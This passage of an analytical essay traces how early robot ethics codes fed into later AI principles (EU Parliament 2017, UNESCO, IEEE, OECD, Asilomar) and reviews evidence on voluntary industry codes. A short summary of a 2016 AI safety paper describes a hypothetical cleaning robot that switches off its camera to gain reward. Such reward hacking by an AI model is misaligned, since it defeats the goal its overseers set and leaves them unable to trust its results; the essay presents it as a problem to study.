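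The French law professor Nathalie Nevejans rejected legal personality for robots in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, an October 2016 study for the Legal Affairs Committee. In April 2018 she and more than 150 other experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics argued in an open letter to the Commission that a robot with the status of a natural person would acquire human rights, and that companies and trusts were poor models because both depend on humans to run them. They also thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. Delvaux replied that she was not sure electronic personhood was a good idea, but that existing law would not be enough.

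The signatories had the stronger argument about personhood. Delvaux was reasonably worried that victims who cannot prove fault need another way to get compensation, but insurance or strict liability can provide one. In October 2020 Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

### The code and licences in the annex

The Charter on Robotics is in the resolution's annex and has four parts.

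| Part | Main content | What could make people comply |
|---|---|---|
| Code for robotics engineers | Benefit people, avoid harm, take precautions, protect privacy, let users undo a robot's actions | Nothing in the code, which is voluntary |
| Code for research ethics committees | Independent review by people from several disciplines, then monitoring until the research ends | A committee can withdraw its approval |
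| Licence for designers | Kill switches, traceable decisions, robots that people can recognise as robots, ethics approval before real-world tests | Nothing, since no body issues the licence |
| Licence for users | Respect other people's privacy, obey the law, do not turn a robot into a weapon | Nothing, since no body issues the licence |

The word "licence" is misleading. A driving licence works because an examiner can refuse it and a court can take it away, but Parliament named no examiner for robot designers and no penalty for designing without a licence. The users' licence also confuses rights with duties. Its opening line permits people to use a robot "without risk or fear of physical or psychological harm", but users cannot ensure this themselves because it depends on the manufacturer, whom the line does not mention.

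Some of the duties are impractical as written. Under the charter, engineers should obtain informed consent before a person has any interaction with a machine. This makes sense for a care robot in someone's bedroom, but a delivery robot on a busy pavement would need the agreement of every passer-by. The rule on kill switches, by contrast, is too loose. Designers should include obvious ones, but only where this is "consistent with reasonable design objectives", so a designer could argue that a switch did not suit the product. This exception is hard to reconcile with human control at all times.

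The provisions on research are stronger. Under the charter, public and private funders should ask for a risk assessment with every proposal for robotics research, and designers should obtain a favourable opinion from an ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment. The funding provision is only a recommendation, but a laboratory that needs a grant has a good reason to answer a funder's questions. The Genoa group knew in 2006 that the EU asked its grant applicants about ethics, but left the procedure out of its final recommendations.

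In a recital, one of the reasons given at the start of a resolution, Parliament held that Asimov's laws are addressed to the people who design, produce and operate robots, because the laws cannot be converted into machine code. The recital turns a fictional code for machines into a code for people, which is the usual approach of roboethics. This reading works for the law against injuring humans, but the law that a robot must protect its own existence makes little sense as a manufacturer's duty. Google DeepMind's robot constitutions have since also weakened the argument that the laws cannot be converted into machine code.

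### Where the wording came from

The resolution credits the charter to work with the Scientific Foresight Unit, part of Parliament's research service, and cites a study on the ethics of "cyber-physical systems" for Parliament's technology assessment panel. Neither credit was in the committee's version of January 2017, so members added both in the last weeks before the vote. The charter also mentions consultation with an unnamed European project on robotics and neuroscience, a description that fits the Human Brain Project, a large EU research programme.

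Neither the resolution nor the charter cites RoboLaw or the British Principles of Robotics, but both left clear traces in the wording.

| Wording in the resolution or its annex | Earlier wording | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| "there are no legal provisions that specifically apply to robotics" | The same | RoboLaw |
| Robots not liable for "acts or omissions that cause damage to third parties" | The same | RoboLaw |
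| "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents" | "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents" | British principles |
| "designed using processes which ensure their safety and security" | "designed using processes which assure their safety and security" | British principles |

Parliament's recital shares more than single phrases with the RoboLaw text in CORDIS. Both move from acts and omissions to the point that people may be liable if they could have foreseen and avoided the robot's behaviour, and then to strict liability. Parliament's call for minimum professional requirements for surgeons who use robots also appeared earlier in RoboLaw. Such specific sentences about robots are very unlikely to match by coincidence or because both texts drew on an older source.

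The evidence that Parliament borrowed from the British principles is nearly as strong. Besides the two close matches, the designers' licence includes a duty not to deceive or exploit vulnerable users, which is the subject of the fourth British principle. The borrowing also introduced a contradiction into the resolution. The British group held that a robot is a tool, so a human is always responsible. A recital in the resolution states that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can count as simple tools, and the option of electronic personhood follows from that view. The annex still repeats the British rule that humans are the responsible agents.

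The Roadmap's influence on Parliament is harder to establish. Parliament does not cite it, and two of the phrases that at first suggest a link, "non-stigmatisation" and "individual responsibility", come from UNESCO's 2005 bioethics declaration, from which the Roadmap had borrowed. Parliament's list of principles for its ethical framework, in paragraph 13, starts with beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice, the four standard principles of medical ethics, familiar from a 1979 textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Two more groups of principles follow, and their order reveals more about a possible link to the Roadmap than their wording does.

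| Principle in paragraph 13, in order | Position in the Roadmap's list | Article in UNESCO's declaration |
|---|---|---|
| **First group** | | |
| Human dignity | 1 | 3 |
| Equality, justice and equity | 2 | 10 |
| Non-discrimination | 5 | 11 |
| Informed consent | 7 | 6 |
| Private and family life, data protection | 8 | 9 |
| **Second group** | | |
| Non-stigmatisation | 5 | 11 |
| Autonomy, individual responsibility | 6 | 5 |
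| Social responsibility | 11 | 14 |

The table omits transparency, which has no counterpart in either list. Within each group, the other principles follow the Roadmap's order rather than UNESCO's. Chance could explain part of this, since many lists begin with human dignity. The early UNESCO draft that Veruggio probably used may also have had the Roadmap's order, but a parliamentary drafter in 2016 had little reason to consult a superseded draft when the adopted declaration was easy to find. The Roadmap, or a later text that repeated its list, is therefore the more likely source. The shared order is moderately good evidence that the Roadmap influenced the resolution, though in a part that imposed no obligations.

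The resolution also has a counterpart to each of the Roadmap's five requests to standards committees: human control, the black box, the register, security and privacy. These ideas were widespread by 2017, so the overlap is only weak evidence that the Roadmap influenced the resolution. The British group, for example, had also suggested a register.

The resolution has fewer links to South Korea's draft charter. It mentions South Korea once, in a list of countries that were considering regulating robotics and AI or had begun to do so. Parliament used the list to argue that Europe should set its own standards so that it would not have to follow other countries' rules, a motive Korean officials would have recognised. But the resolution does not include the most distinctive Korean idea, protecting robots from abuse, and the ideas the two documents share were common elsewhere.

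### The Commission's reply and the turn to AI

Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, gave the Commission's first answer in the debate before the vote. He praised the report but pointed out that EU laws on machinery, product safety and data protection already covered robots. The Commission was consulting interested parties on liability and reviewing the directive on defective products. He said Parliament's proposals would need wider consultation and a detailed study of their effects before the Commission could decide whether to legislate. According to Parliament's record, Moedas wanted an ethical approach that drew on the EU treaty and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. His opening speech did not mention the robot charter, the register or the proposed agency.

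Some members who supported the report were wary of new law. Michał Boni, who spoke for the civil liberties committee, told the chamber that it was too early for strong regulation and that a code of conduct accepted by all sides would be better. The Commission later sent a written response, which Parltrack, a database of parliamentary procedures, lists under 2017. The Commission never proposed the directive on robots that Parliament had requested.

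In April 2018 the Commission published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a strategy that covered software as well as robots, treated robots as one application of AI among many, and promised ethics guidelines for AI. That June it appointed a group of experts to write them, and it set up another group to study liability for new technologies.

Parliament's text helps explain the change. Its definition of a smart robot required at least a minor physical body, which excluded a program that decides who gets a loan or a job interview. Yet members were already worried about such programs. Under paragraph 12, it should always be possible to give the reasons for any decision made with the help of AI that substantially affects someone's life, whether or not a robot is involved. A law limited to robots would have missed many of those decisions.

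Parliament had asked the Commission to take the charter's principles into account when it proposed laws on robotics, but the Commission was now working on AI, which left the charter without a purpose. No EU institution adopted the charter as its own code, and nobody set up a body to issue its licences. Laboratories or manufacturers may have used it voluntarily, but nobody appears to have studied whether they did.

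## 2015 to 2021: from robot ethics to AI principles

In these years the European Commission and many other bodies turned from robots to AI. Between 2016 and 2021 companies, governments and international organisations published dozens of sets of AI principles, most of which barely mention robots. Ideas from roboethics could have reached them by four routes: UNESCO, the EU's ethics advisers, the engineers of the IEEE, and national experts at the OECD. The evidence is good for the UNESCO and IEEE routes and weak for the OECD route. The EU's advisers mostly passed on ideas from human rights law and medical ethics. AI safety began separately, among people worried about superhuman machines, and took little from roboethics.

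### From UNESCO's robot report to its AI Recommendation

COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, set up a working group on robots in September 2015 and adopted the group's report two years later. According to British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*, the idea came from Pugwash rather than from roboticists. Pugwash is a scientists' movement against nuclear weapons, and its president sits on COMEST by right. That may explain why COMEST was firmer about weapons than the Genoa group had been. It concluded that, apart from any legal objection, there is a strong moral principle against letting an armed robot kill a human being.

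COMEST (2017) drew on the roboethics literature. The report credits Veruggio with coining the word, quotes his and Operto's definition, and warns readers not to confuse the field with machine ethics. Its account of the South Korean charter also comes from Veruggio and Operto, and COMEST could not tell whether South Korea had finished it. The report also describes BS 8611 and the European Parliament's draft charter. But its bibliography contains neither the Roadmap nor the British Principles of Robotics, so COMEST seems to have learned of the earliest European work mainly through Veruggio and Operto's later summary.

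COMEST also describes a 2014 code by Laurel Riek and Don Howard for people who work on human-robot interaction. Under the code, robots should behave predictably and have "opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)". The same phrase appears in the European Parliament's licence for robot designers, so the code is a likely source for that part of the charter.

The report's main distinction is between robots that follow a fixed program and "cognitive" robots that learn. If a milking robot with a fixed program injures a cow, the manufacturer is responsible and ordinary law can deal with the case. If the robot learned its technique on the farm, COMEST divides responsibility among the designer, manufacturer, seller and user. Its summary table pairs fixed robots with legislation and standards, and learning robots with codes of practice and the precautionary principle. The accompanying text treats the codes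 as an addition to legal measures, which is more sensible than the table read literally, since that would give the least predictable machines the softest rules.

COMEST saw a danger that spreading responsibility so widely would leave nobody really responsible. It also wanted robots to be traceable, so that investigators could in principle find the cause of everything a robot did or failed to do. It admitted that this is harder when robots learn, because their behaviour then depends on their experience as well as their program.

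In 2019 COMEST completed a study of AI. The abstract of COMEST's *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), as a UNESCO-affiliated centre later posted it, describes the study as building on the robot report. UNESCO's member states then asked for a formal recommendation, and UNESCO appointed experts to draft it. UNESCO's briefing paper for the experts, *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), names the robot report as one of COMEST's two major documents on AI. In the paper, UNESCO also told the experts to consider UNESCO and United Nations sources, a category that included the robot report. Other sources were optional.

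The 2017 report is therefore linked to the 2021 Recommendation by a citation and by an intermediary that carried ideas from one to the other. The table shows how much of the report's content the Recommendation kept.

| Theme | COMEST on robots, 2017 | COMEST on AI, 2019 | UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | Human dignity | Human rights | Human rights and dignity, as a value |
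| Self-determination | Autonomy | Autonomy | Human oversight and determination |
| Harm | Do no harm | None | Proportionality and do no harm |
| Privacy | Privacy | None | Privacy and data protection |
| Responsibility | Responsibility | Responsibility; accountability | Responsibility and accountability |
| Fair treatment | Justice | Inclusiveness | Fairness and non-discrimination |
| Openness | None | Transparency; explainability | Transparency and explainability |
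| Public knowledge | None | Awareness and literacy | Awareness and literacy |
| Environment | None | Sustainability | Sustainability |

The Recommendation's wording is closer to the 2019 study than to the robot report. "Awareness and literacy" is the most informative match, since few other sets of AI principles have such a heading. The robot report included privacy and avoiding harm, and the 2019 list did not, but both were so common by 2021 that the drafters could have taken them from almost anywhere.

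The robot report's influence is clearer in the Recommendation's policy advice. UNESCO asks governments to write guidelines on how people and robots interact, with particular attention to robots in health care, the care of older people and education, and to toy and companion robots. COMEST had covered all of these in 2017, and AI principles of the period seldom mention them. UNESCO also tells governments not to give AI systems legal personality, an idea the European Parliament had raised with its "electronic persons".

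Many people worked on the text, so it is hard to credit any one sentence to COMEST. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation* (2020) reports that a public consultation in 2020 produced more than 50,000 comments. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) records that around 300 participants from 102 member states negotiated the wording the following spring. The text and COMEST's work also have a common source within UNESCO. UNESCO's bioethics section supported the drafters, and its 2005 bioethics declaration already contained dignity, privacy, consent and non-discrimination.

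All 193 UNESCO member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. It is not binding, but UNESCO invites governments to report on what they have done to implement it, generally every four years.

### The EU's ethics advisers and its expert group

The Genoa participants had wanted to bring roboethics before the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE). Twelve years later, the group issued a statement on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems. EGE (2018) criticised "a patchwork of disparate initiatives", called for a common framework that other countries could recognise, and proposed nine principles, including human dignity, responsibility, democracy and sustainability.

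The EGE took its values from the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Veruggio had also listed the Charter as a source for the Roadmap, so the two texts' agreement on dignity or privacy isn't evidence that the roboticists influenced the EGE.

The next step is much better documented. In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people to an expert group on AI. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, state that they build on the EGE's nine principles, but reduce them to four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The first three closely resemble the standard principles of medical ethics.

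"Explicability", meaning roughly that people can understand how a system works and who answers for it, had appeared in 2018 in the principles of AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. This link passes all three tests, since the guidelines cite AI4People, Floridi also sat on the Commission's expert group, and the word is unusual. AI4People had added explicability to the four principles of medical ethics, so this influence came from medical ethics rather than robot ethics. The Roadmap also mentions Floridi, but for his view of machines as moral agents, which the guidelines did not adopt.

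The expert group included people from robot ethics who could have brought in roboethics. Raja Chatila, a French roboticist, had been president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, and Aimee van Wynsberghe had co-founded a foundation for responsible robotics. The first of the guidelines' seven practical requirements is human agency and oversight, and under the transparency requirement, developers should document the data and processes behind a system's decisions. Both ideas are familiar to roboticists and to data protection lawyers, and neither is specific enough to show where it came from.

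Jaan Tallinn, a software entrepreneur who co-founded two organisations concerned with existential risk, was also a member. The guidelines nevertheless mention superintelligence only in a footnote, as a possible long-term concern that many people think unrealistic.

### The robotics society and Ethically Aligned Design

The IEEE's robotics society had had a committee on roboethics since 2004. In 2016 the IEEE's standards arm launched a much larger programme on the ethics of autonomous systems, chaired by Chatila, who had finished his term as president of the robotics society the year before. The programme published drafts of *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016 and December 2017 and a first edition in 2019. COMEST had already welcomed the work in its robot report, when codes for roboticists were still at an early stage.

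*Ethically Aligned Design* contains one of the closest matches to a robot code in any AI document of the period. Under accountability, it calls for registration and record-keeping so that people can always find out who is legally responsible for a particular system. The fifth British principle had required the same for robots. The wording is close, few other sets of AI principles include this requirement, and Winfield, who worked on both documents, could have carried it over.

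The IEEE committee also expanded the idea beyond a number plate, which identifies little more than a car's keeper. The proposed register would record a system's purpose, training data and algorithms, and the goal its designers set for it. For a loan-scoring program, which has no body and no owner present, this is more useful than a name because a regulator could check whether the lender was using the program for its stated purpose.

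The early drafts described a button for asking a care robot why it had just done something, and a secure recorder for accident investigators. Both features later became levels in IEEE 7001.

These links come through Winfield and the British retreat. The robotics society contributed a chairman and a decade of familiarity with the subject, which probably made the programme easier to start. But no requirement in *Ethically Aligned Design* clearly comes from Veruggio's committee.

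AI safety researchers and robot ethicists worked on the same documents for a while, though in separate committees. The 2016 and 2017 drafts had a chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute led its committee. Both institutes work on the dangers of very capable AI. The 2019 edition had no chapter on general intelligence.

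### The OECD's five principles

The OECD's members and six other countries adopted its AI principles in May 2019. The five principles cover:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Joanna Bryson has remarked that the OECD principles are the British robot principles in a different order. Four of the five do match: respect for law and rights, transparency, safety, and a responsible person. The remaining British principle is a rule against killer robots, while the remaining OECD principle concerns economic growth. By 2019 the four that match were also standard in AI documents, so they do not show that the OECD used the British text.

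The OECD's expert group had a South Korean chairman and more than 50 members from governments, companies, universities and unions. The work had begun earlier in Japan, whose communications minister proposed common principles for AI research to the other G7 countries in 2016. Both countries had produced early robot documents, but in each country a different ministry had written them, so shared nationality alone does not show that those documents influenced the OECD's work.

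The OECD's text includes traceability of data, processes and decisions. This resembles the robot recorder, but software engineers and auditors had long kept logs for their own reasons. There is no good evidence that roboethics shaped the OECD principles, although individual experts may well have known it.

### Surveys of AI guidelines and their late start

By 2019 there were enough AI guidelines for researchers to survey their contents. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena examined 84 documents in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). Jessica Fjeld and colleagues compared 36 prominent documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues later analysed 200 in *Worldwide AI ethics*.

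| Survey | Documents | Most common principles | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60), privacy (47) | 88% appeared after 2016 |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Fairness (all), privacy (97%), accountability (97%), transparency (94%) | From 2016 |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Transparency, then reliability and safety, then fairness | Mostly 2017 to 2019 |

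The surveys agree on transparency and fairness, but documents can use the same word for different demands. Jobin and colleagues found that documents diverged on what a principle means, why it matters and who should carry it out. UNESCO gave its drafters the example of a developer who may need more personal data to remove bias from a system. A developer cannot tell from a list containing both fairness and privacy which should take priority.

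Some principles emphasised in the early robot codes were less prominent in later AI documents. Human dignity came first among the Roadmap's 13 principles, but Jobin and colleagues found dignity in only 13 of their 84 documents, and solidarity in six. Human control was the Roadmap's first request to standards committees, but it appeared in 69% of the documents in Fjeld's sample, well behind fairness and privacy.

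A sample that begins in 2016 leaves out the robot-era texts, so a reader could easily conclude that the ethics of intelligent machines began that year. Jobin and colleagues' sample was better because it included the British Principles of Robotics and COMEST's robot report. PT-AI's *Policy Documents & Institutions*, a web list of policy texts, goes further back and includes the Roadmap of 2006.

The gap could also have affected the people writing new principles. Apart from UNESCO's own publications, nothing on the reading list for UNESCO's drafters was older than 2016. The list omitted the Roadmap, the British principles, the Korean charter and even the European Parliament's 2017 robot resolution. It included the survey by Fjeld and colleagues, which had the same gap. The drafters could find earlier writers' proposals for care robots in COMEST's report.

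### The separate origin of AI safety

Worries about controlling intelligent machines are older than the field of AI. Müller traces them to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in 1948 of machines with "unheard-of importance for good and for evil". Two years later Wiener warned that a group of people could use such machines to control everyone else.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the main question of modern AI safety to two later writers, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that machines more intelligent than people could turn out extremely well or catastrophically, so research on alignment, or making their goals match human values, had to begin before they existed. Yudkowsky came to believe that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and cause human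 extinction. Both were already writing on the subject when the Genoa group met in 2006, but the machines they described were well beyond the Roadmap's ten-year horizon.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, founded the year before, brought AI researchers and people concerned about superintelligence together in Puerto Rico. An open letter called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and Elon Musk gave $10 million to fund some of it. The law and ethics section of the attached research agenda covered machine ethics, autonomous weapons and liability for self-driving cars. So the organisers knew some of the questions that robot ethicists asked, even though these were not their main interest.

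*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues (2016), turned the general worry into engineering problems. It defines an accident as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. The running example happens to be a cleaning robot in an office:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because going straight through is faster.
- **Reward hacking:** rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its camera.
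- **Scalable oversight:** it must tell rubbish from a lost phone, but cannot ask its owner about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out mopping techniques and puts a wet mop in a power socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it learned to clean in a factory, and its methods are dangerous in an office.

The Roadmap had also warned that learning robots would become unpredictable, and proposed limiting their autonomy and fitting them with a recorder. Amodei and colleagues instead asked how to specify a goal so that a robot would avoid breaking a vase even if its instructions didn't mention vases. A recorder would not prevent the damage, and an off-switch would prevent it only if someone were watching the robot.

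The paper's approach came from machine learning research, and the robot mainly makes the problems easy to picture. Several of the people who wrote it later held senior positions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives them a much more direct connection to those companies' safety frameworks than any early roboethicist had.

### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute held its next large meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar in California. It chose the site to recall a 1975 meeting there, where biologists discussed the risks of recombining DNA. Blue and Hogan call for more scrutiny of this model, which its admirers credit with building agreement among experts and containing public controversy. Limiting controversy is convenient for the experts, but people outside the meeting may have good reasons to object.

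The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the conference organisers arrived at their principles. They reviewed reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions, and looked for overlaps. They surveyed participants before the conference and revised the list. At the conference, small groups discussed the list and sometimes produced several competing versions of a principle. A final survey measured support for each version. At least 90% of participants supported each of the final 23 principles.

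The account does not name any of the reports, so we can't tell whether they included the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which had come out the month before and would have been an obvious one to read. At least one person could have brought ideas from the draft to Asilomar: Mallah, who worked for the Future of Life Institute and had co-chaired the draft's chapter on general intelligence. But that chapter owed more to AI safety than any other part of the draft did, so anything he took from it was probably not roboethics.

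CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), reports that its researchers and advisers also helped to develop the principles.

A few of the Asilomar principles resemble the robot codes. Under these principles, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, designers share responsibility for how others use their systems, and humans should choose whether to delegate a decision to a machine. These principles are looser than their counterparts in the robot codes. The first implies some record but does not require a recorder, and the principles do not specify who should investigate an accident.

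The early robot codes had nothing comparable to the Asilomar principles on longer-term issues. These principles include planning for advanced AI as a profound change in the history of life, strict controls on self-improving systems, and caution about assuming any upper limit on AI's future capabilities.

Even people who signed disagreed about that caution. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted its logic but thought it suggested that superhuman AI was close, which would distract from job losses and terrorists' use of AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville compared it to cryptography, where designers assume the strongest possible attacker, and argued that nothing would be lost if AI turned out weaker than expected. As of December 2026, Yampolskiy's advice looks better, since AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems that few people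 in 2017 expected machines to solve so soon. Weld's worry about misuse has also proved sound, but it didn't justify assuming a limit on what AI could do.

Some of the signatories later worked on broader AI ethics. Francesca Rossi, then at IBM, joined the EU's expert group the following year. Toby Walsh had proposed the "Turing Red Flag" law that IEEE 7001 drew on. The AI ethics and AI safety communities therefore shared members, though they mostly carried ideas between the two after both had formed.

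### How far apart the two communities are

Roytburg and Miller describe two disagreements that keep the fields apart. Some people in AI ethics object that attention to extinction draws money and talent away from harms that AI already causes, especially to marginalised groups. Some engineers reply that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a system. The Roadmap's bare headings could also be criticised as too vague.

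To measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics or safety. They filtered these with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the results. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9% both.

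They report that 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between researchers on the same side. They also found that 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors could be connected within five steps through shared co-authors, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. This is good evidence of a moderate gap.

Their claim that the connection depends on a few people is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two sides, but the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration reflects how researchers collaborate in general. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had work that matched keywords from both fields. Many of them may have only touched on the other field, but this much overlap does not suggest two isolated groups.

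Roytburg and Miller see the same division in policy. They point out that UNESCO's Recommendation covers fairness at length but does not address long-term catastrophic risks, while the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 focuses on control and largely omits bias. If they are right, relatively few co-authors could have brought roboethics ideas into AI safety after those ideas entered AI ethics through UNESCO or the IEEE. But co-authorship misses much of how ideas spread, since researchers can borrow from people they never work with. Roytburg and Miller also did not count citations, and none of the 12 conferences they studied is devoted to robotics.

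## What studies found when they tested voluntary codes

Nobody appears to have tested whether an early robot ethics code changed what robot makers did. Researchers have tested other voluntary codes for chemical plants, company staff and software developers, most of which also lacked outside enforcement. In most of the studies, having or reading a code made little measurable difference. The main exception is a chemical industry programme that seems to have prevented accidents, although it did not reduce pollution.

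### Responsible Care and chemical pollution

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American chemical industry's main trade association, created a programme called Responsible Care. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member of the association had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes that together contained more than 100 management practices.

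No code set a pollution target that companies had to meet. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases, but each company chose how much to cut and how, whether by redesigning a production line or using less paper in its offices. Once a year the chief executive signed the company's own assessment of its progress and sent it to the association. No outsider had to check the assessment, and in the programme's first decade the association never expelled a member for falling short.

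*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 paper by the business scholars King and Lenox, compared members with the rest of the industry. King and Lenox used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and line of business.

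Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully have advertised large reductions. But after 1990 other firms began improving faster, while members continued at about their old pace.

King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between firms. The gap between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. This comparison relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the programme reduced pollution, but not to conclude that it made pollution worse.

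### Selection bias

King and Lenox could not choose at random which firms joined. Selection bias arises when firms that choose to join a programme already differ from those that stay out. Suppose an industry with ten plants of equal size introduces a code that has no effect. Five clean plants each release 40 tonnes of waste a year, and five dirty plants each release 100. Four clean plants join because they already comply with the code, and one dirty plant joins to improve its reputation.

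| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Clean plants | 4 | 1 |
| Dirty plants | 1 | 4 |
| Average release when the code begins | 52 tonnes | 88 tonnes |
| Average release a year later | 44 tonnes | 86 tonnes |

Someone who compared members with non-members when the code began would find members 36 tonnes cleaner and might credit the code. Measuring change over time does not necessarily solve this problem. All five clean plants had already ordered filters that cut their releases by 10 tonnes each. After a year, members have improved by an average of 8 tonnes and non-members by 2, so the code appears to make plants improve four times as fast even though it has no effect.

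The bias could also make Responsible Care look less effective than it was, if firms joined because they were struggling to cut pollution and wanted advice.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove the bias, using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences that made a firm more likely to join but did not directly affect the plant they were measuring. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Pressure from regulators over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join the programme, and its Louisiana plant would then enter too, although nothing had changed there. If the programme worked, plants that entered for such reasons should become cleaner than similar plants outside it.

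They estimated that membership instead raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equaled the loss of nearly four years of progress. The draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution relative to a plant's size, found no reduction on average and an increase of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but none of the versions showed a benefit. The method also assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not make it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana, which statistical checks can support but not prove.

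King and Lenox had suggested that a code could make things worse, because membership can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless firms look alike, so campaigners and customers no longer know which firms to pressure. There is some evidence that the industry got the protection it wanted. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the industry set up its programme.

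### Fewer accidents, and a disappointing test of certification

The same programme did much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 per 100 plants. The true effect could be large or fairly modest, but both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents.

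A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and stops production, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. King and Lenox had argued that a voluntary programme can spread good practice if the practice is also profitable for the firm that adopts it. By the same reasoning, a robot maker has more reason to follow a code's advice on preventing injuries that would ruin sales than its advice on protecting the privacy of a patient's visitors, who are not its customers.

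King and Lenox thought that self-regulation might need penalties administered by "informed outsiders". The industry did change its Responsible Care programme. It replied to their findings in the Duke Chronicle (2002), saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. Andrew King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

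From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an outside body, so economists could test whether outside checks would make the code work. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members and non-members at 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same period.

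Certification may still have had a small effect that was hidden by the yearly variation in a plant's emissions. But these results are a reason not to assume that outside inspection is enough. If the inspector checks only that a company has procedures for managing waste, the company can pass without releasing less waste. IEEE 7001 carries a similar risk, because a robot can comply with little more than a manual.

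### Seventy-nine studies of company codes

There is far more research on the codes that companies write for their own staff. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 studies. Codes were effective in 35% of them and had a weak positive effect in 16%. Another 33% showed no significant effect, 14% had mixed results, and one study suggested that codes could do harm.

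These figures cannot simply be tallied to show whether codes work, because the studies defined a code differently and used different measures of success, from less fraud to a better reputation. Most (61%) relied on people's perceptions of what happened at work, and questionnaires tended to produce the most favourable results. In one survey, 91% of managers said they were satisfied with their own company's code. Their satisfaction may well be justified, but managers also have an interest in believing that their company's code works.

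Only four of the studies used more or less objective records of conduct. In one, Mathews examined 485 American manufacturers and the civil actions that four federal agencies brought against them between 1973 and 1980. Codes had a slight effect that was not statistically significant. Kaptein and Schwartz point out that a company may write a code because it fears legal action. Firms with codes would then have worse records for reasons unrelated to the code, which is another example of selection bias.

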